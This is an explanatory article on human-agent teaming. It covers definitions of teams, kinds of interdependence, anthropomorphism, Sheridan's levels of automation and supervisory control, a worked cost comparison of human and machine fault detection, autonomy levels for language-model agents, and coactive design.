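# Human-agent teaming: designing teams of people and software agents without treating the agents as human

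## What a human-agent team is, and what anthropomorphism means here

Human-agent teaming is the study of how people and software agents can share work. Much of the literature uses the names human-autonomy teaming and human-AI teaming. Experiments range from aircraft and search-and-rescue simulators to medical diagnosis, video games and office work. Researchers borrow heavily from the psychology of human teams, but they disagree about how much they should borrow. They dispute how much of human teamwork an agent needs to work well with people, and whether it must resemble a person to have it.

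One much-studied team flies a reconnaissance drone in a simulator. A navigator plans the route and passes on the speed and altitude limits at each target, a pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and a photographer runs the camera. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a version in which the navigator and photographer are people and the pilot is a program. The three communicate by text chat during 40-minute missions. A good photograph takes three exchanges in a set order. The navigator tells the pilot about the coming target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera, and the photographer then tells both teammates whether the picture came out.

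The pilot in this crew is a software agent, a program that pursues a goal over several steps without needing a command for each one. Its role is the part of the work it does, just as the navigator's role is to plan the route. The three crew members are interdependent because what one can do depends on what another has done. If the pilot flies the drone too high, for example, the photographer's picture is useless even with perfect camera settings.

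### When a machine counts as a team member

Researchers have had to define what counts as a team because people share work with plenty of software without calling the result a team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2022) gives a widely cited definition, which it used to select the 76 empirical papers it reviewed. Under this definition, a human-autonomy team has one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who depend on each other in both their activities and their outcomes. They pursue a common goal as a collective, and the people involved see each member as distinct, with its own role.

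O'Neill and colleagues count a machine as autonomous from step five of a ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer that ignores the person. At step five, the machine works out a course of action and carries it out once a person approves. A program that only narrows down the options, or suggests one, is still a tool, however much people depend on it.

The recognition condition is different because it concerns what people think, not what the machine does. If two crews flew the same missions with the same software pilot, but one thought of it as a crewmate and the other as an elaborate autopilot, only the first would be a team. O'Neill and colleagues support the condition by citing experiments in which people worked less effectively with an agent they regarded as a tool. But that is an empirical finding, and it is awkward to ask what recognition contributes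 to a team if the definition of a team already requires it. Researchers can instead measure recognition, as Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) did in *Is it me or is it us*. They varied an agent's autonomy in an experiment with 94 participants, and one of the outcomes they measured was whether participants saw the agent as a team member or a tool.

Other definitions require less or more of an agent. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The report adds that "teammate" implies neither humanness nor any loss of human control, and that people and animals make good teams, which may be a better model for AI than teams of people. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta et al., 2023) reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind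 of collaboration, and also requires social bonding, meaning the cohesion that holds a group together. This definition means an agent has to be something people can bond with, so it settles much of the argument about human-likeness before any experiment starts.

A simpler definition, close to the committee's, is that a human-agent team consists of at least one person and one agent that have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a common goal. This definition leaves the earlier argument unresolved.

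### Four kinds of interdependence

Interdependence varies in kind as well as amount. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) distinguishes four kinds, taken from *Task Types and Team-Level Attributes* (Jessica Wildman and colleagues, 2011), a synthesis of older team classifications.

Interdependence is *pooled* when each member contributes to the result without interacting with the others. A person and an agent might each tag half of a photo archive for a shared catalogue. It is *sequential* when one member has to act before another can, as when a model proposes what an image shows and a person then decides. *Reciprocal* interdependence is a back-and-forth between two members. In one experiment with the cooking game *Overcooked*, the person and the agent each had access to only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, so neither could finish an order alone. *Intensive*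 interdependence means that all the members work together as a unit. Hughes and Habli classify a crew of navigator, pilot and photographer as intensive because all three talk to one another throughout, and a late message from any of them holds up the rest, even though the set order of their exchanges makes the crew look sequential.

Hughes and Habli found no pooled teams in the experiments they reviewed. A pooled arrangement would arguably fail O'Neill and colleagues' test, because its members depend on each other for the outcome but not to do their own work.

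### One name for several kinds of team

Hughes and Habli, of the University of York, set out to learn what kinds of team experimenters have studied. They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" and got 552 records. Removing duplicates, books and similar items left 366, of which 288 had the phrase in the title or keywords, and 252 of those were on topic and accessible. Of these 252 papers, 111 used the phrase only to refer to the performance of a system that included people and AI, and didn't describe the set-up any further. Removing those, along with papers about building AI systems, left 119, of which 57 described experiments. Four of the 57 involved no AI, which left 53 papers reporting 54 studies.

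They then coded each study for the kind of interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who leads and how messages flow, and clustered the studies whose codes matched. Five clusters had at least three studies.

| Cluster | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | one person, one AI | sequential | different | one member | AI suggests an image label, person decides |
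| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | three or more | intensive | different | shared | drone crew photographs targets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | one person, one AI | reciprocal | different | one member | *Overcooked*, with the cooking steps divided |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | one person, one AI | reciprocal | interchangeable | shared | two players in the car-football game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | three or more | intensive | interchangeable | shared | several people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

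Of the other twelve studies, four form two pairs and eight match nothing else.

Hughes and Habli doubt that a finding from one cluster holds in another, because the clusters differ in the features that the findings are about. For example, an experiment with *Rocket League* might show how a person and an AI can best share leadership, but that would be of little use to someone designing an image-labelling assistant, where the person always makes the final decision. Matching studies by team size does not help either, since three of the five clusters consist of one person and one AI. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 empirical studies, also describes the evidence as dispersed across domains and constructs.

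The doubt is reasonable, but it rests on how the teams are built, not on a comparison of results. Nobody in this exercise checked whether an effect found in one cluster, such as an effect on trust, is absent in another, and some effects may well carry over. The sorting also has two weaknesses, since one author did all of the coding and the search phrase missed work labeled "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teaming, which includes a good part of the drone research. Still, anyone who reads that "human-AI teams" do better or worse under some condition should ask which kind of team the experimenters studied.

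The same exercise shows how loosely researchers use the word "teammate". In the AI assistant cluster, the person could do the whole task alone and keeps the final decision, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes the AI more than a tool. By O'Neill and colleagues' threshold, a program that only suggests a label is a tool. In the two equanimity clusters, the person and the AI do the same job, although a common definition requires each to have unique capabilities. Removing all three clusters would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%.

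### Three things called anthropomorphism

Hughes and Habli think part of the problem is that researchers took their definitions from human teams and so judge computers by human characteristics. They remark that, with a generous enough reading, even a calculator could have teaming qualities. Judging computers this way is a scholarly form of anthropomorphism, which means treating something non-human as human.

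In work on agents, "anthropomorphism" refers to three separate things. Designers anthropomorphise an agent when they give it a name, a voice or a persona. Organisations do so when they give it a human role or title, such as colleague or employee. Users do so when they believe it has a mind. The three often occur together, as when a firm introduces a chatbot with a first name as its newest hire, so it is easy to assume that one leads to the others.

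A machine can have a human feature or do a human job without people thinking it has a mind. A car's navigation system speaks in a human voice, but it has no position in an organisation, and few drivers think it minds being ignored. An aircraft's autopilot takes its name and much of its work from a human job, but it looks like a control panel, and its users don't think it has a mind. Conversely, the National Academies committee notes that people anthropomorphise cars and Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, which have neither a human shape nor a job title.

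Some experiments have deliberately separated what people believe about a teammate from what the teammate is. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some drone crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent and others that it was a person at a remote location. The pilot's role was the same in both cases. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) used 46 teams made up entirely of people, some of whom they led to believe that their teammates were autonomous agents. Belief can also vary while the design stays fixed. In *Cracking the Case Together* (2026), participants solved a mystery in conversation with the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their perceptions of it ranged from teammate or colleague to tool.

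Belief is the hardest of the three to determine. Someone who swears at a printer does not usually think it has a mind, so words and behaviour are not enough to show what a person believes. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, found that people often treat a human-like conversational agent differently from how they say they see it.

The software pilot shows a fourth kind of resemblance, in how it works internally. Its builders at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that reproduces processes such as memory retrieval, so it imitates human thinking more closely than most agents do. The navigator and the photographer, however, see only its lines of chat.

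The National Academies committee accepts calling an AI system a teammate, which is a human role, but considers it misleading to encourage anthropomorphism by giving the system human-like features. These positions seem contradictory only if anthropomorphism is treated as a single thing.

### Three questions behind "tool or teammate?"

*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a November 2026 paper by Greta Ontrup, Magdalena Wischnewski and eight co-authors, applies a similar separation to the whole debate. It was presented at BritCHI, a conference in London. The paper distinguishes three questions, according to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the German research centre where Ontrup and Wischnewski work. The functional question is which tasks a system performs, which decisions it supports and how independently it operates. The normative question is what role people should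 allow it to play, who remains accountable and how much control humans keep. The experiential question is how people perceive the system and behave towards it.

The answers can differ. In the drone crew, the functional answer is that the program does a pilot's job. The experiential answer depends on whether the navigator and the photographer come to treat it as one of the crew. Neither answer settles who is responsible if the drone strays off its route, because a program cannot take on a human pilot's ethical or legal responsibilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often the answers differ in practice. Its distinctions do help to sort the definitions, though. O'Neill and colleagues combine a functional test (interdependence and a level of autonomy) with an experiential one (recognition), while Hughes and Habli's clusters are almost entirely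 functional. A title such as "colleague" is ambiguous for the same reason, since a manager may use it loosely to describe what the agent does and staff may take it as a statement about who is responsible.

Researchers hold four main views on how to build such teams. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens would divide a task into functions, decide how much of each the machine does, and have a person supervise. Those who design for interdependence start from what people and agents need from one another, and want agents whose work others can see, predict and redirect. A third group would build powerful tools and keep the word "teammate" for people. A fourth would give agents human-like social skills because they expect people to work best with a partner that behaves like a person.

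## First view: assign each function a stage and a level, with a person supervising

The oldest of the four views treats teamwork as dividing up a job. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the right fact at the right time, reasoning inductively and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing several things at once. A designer could use the list to give each function to whichever did it better.

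*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, cites the psychologist Neville Moray's complaint that lists like this go out of date as technology advances. Software now recognises many of the patterns that Fitts left to people. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, objected that using the list properly requires data about the particular job, and that most of those data don't exist. He still thought Fitts was right that people and machines complement each other. But the list has only two columns, so a designer who follows it assigns each function entirely to people or entirely to machines.

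### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation to cover the range between the columns. They were working on remote-controlled vehicles that search, recover objects and handle equipment under water. Divers were reaching their limits at depth, many of the tasks varied too much for fixed automation, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work unaided, so partial automation was the realistic option. The table paraphrases Sheridan's 1992 version of the scale.

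| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
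| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

Levels five and six differ in what happens when the person does not respond. At level five the computer does not act until the person approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level seven upwards the computer acts first, and levels seven to nine differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

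### What the supervisor does

In the middle of this scale, a person is in charge of a machine without operating it directly. Sheridan called this supervisory control. The person sets goals for the machine, monitors it and intervenes, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. According to Hawley and colleagues, the idea grew out of a problem in space flight. A signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so an operator on Earth steering it directly is always reacting to a situation that has passed. Sheridan proposed splitting control between people on the ground and a computer on board.

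SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks developed for a thesis at MIT in the late 1970s, applied the idea to a robot arm. To program the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides it to the nut, records the position with a button, and then records a grasp and a half turn. The arm then pulls to test whether the nut is free. If it meets more than a set force, it lets go, returns to its starting position and turns the nut again. The operator can store the sequence under one button and reuse it on nuts at other angles, because the program measures positions from wherever the arm starts. While the program runs, the operator can press stop or take hold of the controls.

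This small job contains all five of the tasks that, in Sheridan's account, stay with the person in very different systems:

- **Planning:** deciding what to do and in what order, such as removing the nut before putting it in a box.
- **Instructing**, which Sheridan calls teaching: giving the machine its goals and commands, here by recording the movements.
- **Monitoring:** watching whether the machine is doing what it should.
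- **Intervening:** stopping the machine, correcting its instructions or taking over.
- **Learning:** using experience to predict how the machine will behave next time.

Sheridan arranged the tasks as three loops, one inside another. Monitoring is the inner loop, since one check leads to the next. The middle loop runs from intervening back to instructing, because a machine usually needs new instructions after someone stops it. The outer loop runs from learning back to planning. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) also treated discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate step.

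Supervising can be harder than it sounds. Hawley and colleagues point out that the operator has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. The operator also needs the expertise to recognise correct behaviour, and people lose expertise when they stop doing the work themselves.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly describe how a machine and a person reach a decision and act on it, but machines also gather and process information before anyone decides. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides automation into four stages, which roughly follow how a person senses a situation, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. Each stage can have any level from fully manual to fully automatic. The examples below come from air traffic control.

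| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The display shows every aircraft and highlights some | The display filters out aircraft that the software treats as irrelevant |
| Analysing information | Software extends each aircraft's path a few minutes ahead | Software combines paths, speeds and weather into one conflict warning |
| Selecting a decision | Software lists possible new routes | Software chooses the route |
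| Carrying out an action | The controller gives each instruction by voice | Software transmits the instruction |

A system therefore has four levels, one for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of THAAD, an American missile-defence system. It is highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and choosing a response, but much less so in the last stage, where a person controls the launch. Researchers sometimes combine stage and level into a *degree of automation*, which rises as automation reaches later stages or higher levels.

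Separating the stages makes it easier to see where a system went wrong. In both Gulf wars, crews ran Patriot, another American air-defence system, in a fully automatic mode that operators monitored. It successfully engaged ballistic missiles but also engaged friendly forces, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to misclassified radar tracks. Misclassification is a fault in analysing information. It produces a wrong label on a screen if only that stage is automated, but can lead to a launch if the later stages are automatic too and no operator notices in time.

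### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues offer the model as a design procedure, which goes roughly as follows.

1. List the functions that a machine could take over, and sort them into the four stages.
2. For each function, consider the levels from manual to fully automatic.
3. Ask how each level would affect the person's performance, and drop the levels that would make it worse. These are the primary criteria.
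4. Check the remaining levels against secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost.
5. Choose a level, and go back through the steps if tests turn up problems.

In the paper's illustration, research has found that people and the system perform better at level four than by hand, but worse above level six. The primary criteria therefore narrow the choice to levels four to six, and the secondary criteria decide among those three.

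The primary criteria cover four effects on the person. The first is mental workload, which automation can raise as well as lower. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned in the 2003 edition of its human factors standard about automation that adds work during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy, and removes it during the cruise, when they have little to do. The second is situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A controller who chose an aircraft's new route will probably remember it better than one who watched software choose it. The third is complacency, or checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. The fourth is loss of skill, which may show only when the machine fails and the person has to take over.

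Parasuraman and colleagues considered the person before the machine's reliability, which an engineer might have considered first, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Even a very reliable machine fails occasionally, and the person who has to deal with the failure may have spent months watching it work.

### Recommended levels for air traffic control

For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the system proves reliable. For selecting decisions, they accept high levels only where the risk is low. Otherwise the software should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level four on the ten-level scale. They add that designers who do automate risky decisions to a high level should automate the resulting action only moderately, so that the controller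 has a last chance to reconsider.

Suppose a storm blocks an airliner's route. Software can collect the weather and radar data, project the paths of nearby aircraft, warn that the obvious detour leads too close to another flight, and suggest a different one. The controller then decides and gives the instruction. If the prediction was wrong, the controller may still notice, perhaps because a pilot has just reported that the storm is moving. This arrangement puts most of the automation in the early stages and gives a person the chance to catch an error before it becomes an instruction to an aircraft.

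That protection depends on what the controller can see. A filter that hides an aircraft at the first stage hides it from the controller, who is supposed to catch mistakes at the third. This is one reason the recommendation for high automation in the early stages applies only if the automation is reliable.

The FAA standard is similar but stricter in places. Users must stay in command, and designers may automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing the user's involvement, situation awareness or performance. Applied literally, that rule would exclude much useful automation, because automating a function nearly always reduces someone's involvement in it.

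Parasuraman and colleagues' criteria for deciding what to automate, and how far, can conflict. For example, a higher level of automation can cut workload but also make people less aware of the situation, and a designer still has to judge which matters more. Their description of the model as an "objective basis" for these decisions is therefore too strong.

### The expected cost of misses and false alarms

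Reliability and the cost of errors are easier to put into numbers. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect faults. It uses the probability of a fault, each side's rates of misses and false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. A simplified formula in the same spirit counts only the costs of errors:

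expected cost = *p*(1 − *H*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*F* × *A*

Here *p* is the chance of a fault on any one occasion, *H* is the hit rate (the share of faults detected), *F* is the false-alarm rate (the share of fault-free occasions that set off an alarm), *M* is the loss from a miss and *A* is the loss from a false alarm. The first term is the expected loss from misses and the second is the expected loss from false alarms.

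The numbers in this example are invented. Faults occur on 1% of occasions, and each miss costs 1,000 units. The person catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of fault-free occasions. The machine catches 98% but raises a false alarm on 10%. If a false alarm costs 5 units, the person's expected cost per occasion is 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 5 = 1.099. The machine's is 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.695, so the machine is better. If a false alarm costs 20 units, the person is better, with an expected cost of 1.396 against the machine's 2.18. The two expected costs are equal when a false alarm costs about 10.1 units.

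Each detector was equally accurate in both cases. Only the loss from stopping work unnecessarily changed, so a list of strengths like Fitts's isn't enough to decide who should do a job. The frequency of faults matters too. If a false alarm causes a loss of 5 units but faults occur on only 0.1% of occasions, the person again has the lower expected loss, at about 0.20 units against 0.52.

Designers can also combine the two. If the person and the machine make mistakes independently, the same formula applies whether the alarm sounds when either detects a fault or only when both do.

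| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if *A* = 5 | Cost if *A* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.900 | 0.020 | 1.099 | 1.396 |
| Machine alone | 0.980 | 0.100 | 0.695 | 2.180 |
| Alarm if either detects a fault | 0.998 | 0.118 | 0.604 | 2.356 |
| Alarm only if both detect a fault | 0.882 | 0.002 | 1.190 | 1.220 |

A combination is best in each cost column, though a different one each time, and the wrong combination is worse than the better member alone. This fits Sheridan's general claim, in the short undated statement *Automation*, that some combination of people and machines is better than either alone. But the figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the person is meant to confirm every alarm but has got used to approving them, the pair detects exactly what the machine detects, and at 20 units per false alarm the cost rises from 1.22 back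 to 2.18.

The opposite mistake is just as plausible. With these numbers, only about 9% of the machine's alarms are real, so someone who has answered ten false alarms in a row may ignore the eleventh. The formula treats hit rates as fixed, but working alongside a machine changes them, which is why the primary criteria exist.

### Adaptive automation

The right level may depend on how busy the person is, so adaptive automation changes the level during the work. A controller might choose routes by hand while ten aircraft are in the sector, and get suggestions from software once there are twenty. In the cost formula, a false alarm that costs 5 units when there is time to check it may cost 20 when there isn't, and that changes which detector is better.

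Patriot has a limited version of this. According to Hawley and colleagues, an operator hands activities to the computer by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode, and can take them back. Sheridan calls this *trading* control and distinguishes it from *sharing* control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of the work at the same time. A driver using cruise control shares control, because the car holds the speed while the driver steers.

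Someone or something has to decide when the level changes. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) treats this "allocation authority" as separate from the level itself. If the person decides, they stay in command but take on another task when they have the least time for it. If the machine decides, it can react to an event, a drop in the person's performance or signs of overload such as a change in heart rate. But it may also take over against the person's wishes, or hand work back to someone who has lost track of what is going on.

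Under the FAA standard, users should generally be able to override automation, except when there is not enough time for the user to decide. The exception is hard to avoid, since a veto does little for someone who has no time to use it. Adaptive automation has one advantage over a fixed high level of automation, because regular periods of manual work can keep a person's skills in practice. However, the person has to know at all times which mode the system is in.

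### Autonomy levels for language-model agents

The scheme is still used for machines newer than the ones it was designed for. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels for agents built on language models and name each after the role left to the user. At each level, they ask the same agent, with the same model and tools, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

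| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks about direction and sources; the user can comment or pause it but not take over |
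| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for things like passwords or confirmation of the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity logs or switch it off |

The agent is the same in every row, so the example supports the paper's main argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can give a strong agent low autonomy by making it check with the user before each step. A simple program that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has high autonomy even though it can do very little.

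The newer scheme differs from the older scales in how much planning the machine does. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues could describe problem solving and planning in unfamiliar situations as work that only human operators did. In the newer scheme the agent drafts the plan from level two upward, and at level four it stops asking for comments on it. The approver no longer does the first of Sheridan's five tasks or most of the second, and mainly monitors and intervenes. Feng and colleagues worry that users in this position will disengage and approve whatever the agent submits.

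The scheme also gives the whole agent a single level, where the 2000 model would give it four, one for each stage. A single level can't show that some stages are more automated than others. In the level-four example, the agent skips most articles it can't open and chooses which datasets to analyse. The user confirms the report's format but has no say in its content. A designer who rated each stage separately would see that acquiring information is highly automated, and might have the agent list what it left out.

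Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Evaluators would determine the level by running the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved, then gradually adding help until it reached a chosen success rate. This test fits awkwardly with their main argument because it measures capability along with the design decision. An agent that never asks for help and often fails is operating at level five by design, but it would not be certified at that level because it would miss the success rate.

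Other schemes from 2026 take the same approach. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for programming work and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The labels need care because the same one can mean different things in different schemes. In one scheme compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user and the agent leads the work.

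Whether such levels predict how well supervisors perform is a matter for experiments, and some researchers reject the idea of levels altogether.

### Why this view needs no human-like agent

Sheridan took the idea of supervision from human organisations. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on research needs for space, he explains supervisory control by analogy with a person who directs and monitors a subordinate. In his 1984 report, he says that a computer that gives advice is like an organisation's research staff, and one that issues commands is like its production staff. The analogies are about who gives orders and who reports to whom. The subordinate in the space chapter is a robot arm with sensors, which a person can supervise without believing it has a mind.

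A supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing, what it is about to do and whether it is working properly, and needs a way to overrule it. The FAA's minimum requirements for an automated system are close to this list, and an ordinary control panel can meet them. Language can help, and Sheridan wanted the computer that deals with the operator to use "human-oriented language" for the purpose of giving commands and getting reports. The cost formula has no term for a name or a personality, which could affect the result only by changing how carefully the person checks the machine's work.

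An agent that has to consult people needs some information about them. Feng and colleagues say that an agent at level three should identify what expertise and preferences its user can contribute and choose when to consult that user, which may take training with them. A good human assistant learns the same things about a manager, but an agent could get this information from a record of past decisions and display its questions in a plain text box.

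## Second view: design for interdependence between people and agents

Researchers who take the second view start with how an agent's work will fit with everyone else's, which giving the agent a function does not settle. The software pilot in the drone crew could hold every altitude exactly and still spoil a photograph by starting to climb before the photographer had finished. These researchers think an agent can be a "team player" without resembling a person.

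The view's best-known statement is *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich. It is about joint activity, in which people coordinate over a series of actions. The idea comes from Herbert Clark's work on language, which Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended to teams in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). Clark compared playing a solo with playing in a duet. The notes may be the same, but in a duet each player also has to listen, keep time with the other and recover when the other slips.

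### What joint activity requires

One of Klein and colleagues' four requirements is an agreement to work together, which they call the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit, and people have to keep renewing it. Each person puts some short-term goals aside for the joint one, corrects any misunderstandings they notice, and warns the others before dropping out. Drivers on a busy road have such an agreement even though each only wants to get home safely. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may break the usual rules, and turns on the hazard lights so that others stop relying on that driver to follow them.

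Participants also have to be predictable enough for the others to plan around them. Members of skilled teams learn to predict each other by working together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. Mutual directability means that participants can redirect each other when conditions or priorities change, and respond when they are redirected themselves.

The remaining requirement is common ground, meaning the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let participants understand each other's signals. At an Army exercise that the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The technology didn't show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander phoned a staff member to make sure that he or she had seen it.

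The ten challenges translate these requirements into demands on an agent. The paper presents them as a plain list. Most of them bear on more than one requirement, but a reasonable grouping is this:

| Requirement | What the agent has to do (with the paper's numbering) |
|---|---|
| Agreement to work together | Take on the agreement and signal when it can't keep to it (1); help keep the cost of coordinating down (10) |
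| Mutual predictability | Model the others' intentions and progress (2); act predictably and foresee what others will do (3) |
| Mutual directability | Accept direction (4); negotiate goals (7); plan in a way that others can revise (8) |
| Common ground | Make its status and intentions obvious (5); interpret other people's signals (6); help direct attention to what matters (9) |

An agent can do its own job well and still fail at these, as an example from aviation shows. When ice builds up on a wing and makes the lift uneven, the automation compensates without showing the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that the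 plane was getting harder to hold level. The crew needs that information, but a gauge showing how much the automation is correcting might supply it as well as a voice would.

Some of the challenges conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues expect operators to be reluctant to adapt to it in return. Every signal that keeps people informed also takes time to send and read. But the paper also suggests letting people set policies, which are explicit limits on what an agent may do in a given situation, and change them without rewriting the agent's code. This makes the agent both easier to direct and, within those limits, easier to predict.

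### From requirements to a design method

A list of good team qualities does not tell an engineer what to build. That is the complaint behind Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, who turn the requirements into a procedure. They reduce them to three properties of the link between a person and a machine:

- **Observability:** others can see the relevant parts of a member's status and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
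- **Predictability:** others can foresee a member's actions well enough to rely on them in their own plans.
- **Directability:** others can influence what a member does, whether by command, by suggestion or by passing on a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so the machine also needs to observe and predict the person. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had named only observability and directability, and counted seeing what an agent will do next as part of observability.

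Designers use the procedure to find two kinds of dependency. A dependency is *hard* when a member lacks something the job requires, as when a robot cannot open a door. It is *soft* when a member could manage alone but would do better with help. People respond to soft dependencies when they tell a colleague that they are running late, that it has started to rain or that there is a step ahead. Johnson and colleagues think that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation, without measurements.

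In outline, a designer works through these steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list the capacities that each one needs, such as sensing, knowledge, judgement or strength.
2. List the possible arrangements, with one member performing each subtask and the others supporting, and then swap the roles.
3. Rate how well each performer could do the work alone, and how much each supporter could help.
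4. Find the dependencies: capacities that one member lacks and another has, capacities that are unreliable and that someone could back up, and capacities that overlap.
5. Choose which dependencies to support, and work out who must be able to observe, predict or direct what.
6. Build something that meets those needs, check how it affects the other dependencies, and go round again.

The ratings use four colours, which mean different things for performers and supporters.

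| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Help is required |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could tell from a picture, so the person had to be able to see the obstacle (observability), the answer had to change the robot's route (directability), and the robot had to ask reliably before going ahead (predictability). Fong used a handheld screen that showed a photograph and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

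Designers need to return to the earlier steps after building something, because a remedy can create new dependencies. For example, a guide dog gives a blind person a way to avoid obstacles, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

### Picking up a hose

The researchers' own example comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response competition held in 2013 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, to which several of them belonged, had to get a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas to pick up a hose. The operator worked remotely, saw only what the interface displayed, and had a delay of at least half a second on the connection. Part of the team's analysis, with the ratings put into words, looks like this:

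| Capacity needed | Robot | Operator | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a footstep | Does it | Can contribute little | Robot alone |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Does it easily | Operator, who then informs the robot |
| Position the hand | Can do it, not fully reliably | Can do it, not fully reliably | Either, with or without the other's help |
| Check the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it, given a good view | Operator |

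Help from a person that arrives half a second late cannot keep a robot balanced. Because the robot could not depend on a person for its footsteps, the team put a lot of work into making the walking software reliable.

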